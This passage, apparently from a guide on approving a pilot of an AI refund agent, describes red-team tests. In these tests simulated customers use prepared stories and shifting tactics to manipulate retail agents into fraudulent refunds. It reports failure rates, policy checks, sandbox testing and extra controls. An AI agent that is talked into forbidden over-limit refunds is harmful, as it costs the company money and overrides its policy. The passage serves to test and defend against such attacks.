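Customers can also keep pressing an agent after it refuses, which a fixed set of 20 notes doesn't test. In *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model played customers who used a prepared story and changed tactics when a retail agent refused. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 36% of these conversations, compared with 22% when the simulated customer had the same goal but no prepared tactics. The failure rate rose to 51% when the customer first made an unrelated, honest request. These figures include cases where the agent resisted the fraud but didn't then complete the legitimate request, so they overstate how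 often the agent took a forbidden action.

Hashemi Rad and colleagues also added deterministic checks based on the retailer's policy. The failure rate fell from 36% to 29% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 28% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.8. The checks could compare a request with the database, but they could miss violations evident only from the conversation. The amount is easier for Srivastava's authorisation service to check because every refund request includes it, whereas the database often doesn't show whether the customer should get the refund.

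### Should a careful approver sign?

There is a good argument for starting small. The 2014 paper on fault-free software observes that an aircraft maker can't run enough test flights to cover the tens of millions of flights that a successful model will make. The tests may still justify flying a few aircraft for the first six months, and six months without a failure then help to justify flying a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, a formal version of this idea for self-driving cars.

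The argument works less well for the refund agent because an honest customer's ticket never tests whether the service can stop an over-limit refund, whereas every flight uses the aircraft's software. With nine hostile notes in 900 tickets, the service might have to block only one or two requests in the whole pilot. If there were two and it blocked them both, the company would have 62 clean attempts instead of 60.

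A careful approver should refuse to sign at first, because better evidence would be easy to get. A script could send thousands of varied over-limit requests through the sandbox, and 2,995 without a failure would lower the one-sided bound to 0.1%. On the earlier assumptions, that would reduce the expected loss after a full launch from four over-limit refunds a month to less than one a year. A person should also spend a few days looking for weaknesses that the script misses.

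The approver should ask for three other changes. The company's payment provider, or some other system that doesn't depend on the authorisation service, should cap total refunds per day. The company should plant bad requests to test the staff who approve refunds, as with the mailbox clerks, because R-BED doesn't count human approval as a control until somebody has tested it. The acceptance needs an entry for repeated small frauds, with a yearly limit on losses.

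With those changes, signing for 30 days would be reasonable. The worst loss through refunds would be 30 times the daily cap, which the company can compare with its tolerance. Before extending the pilot, the approver should ask how many over-limit requests the service refused. If it refused none, the company should base its decision on the sandbox tests, because the pilot has added almost no evidence to them.
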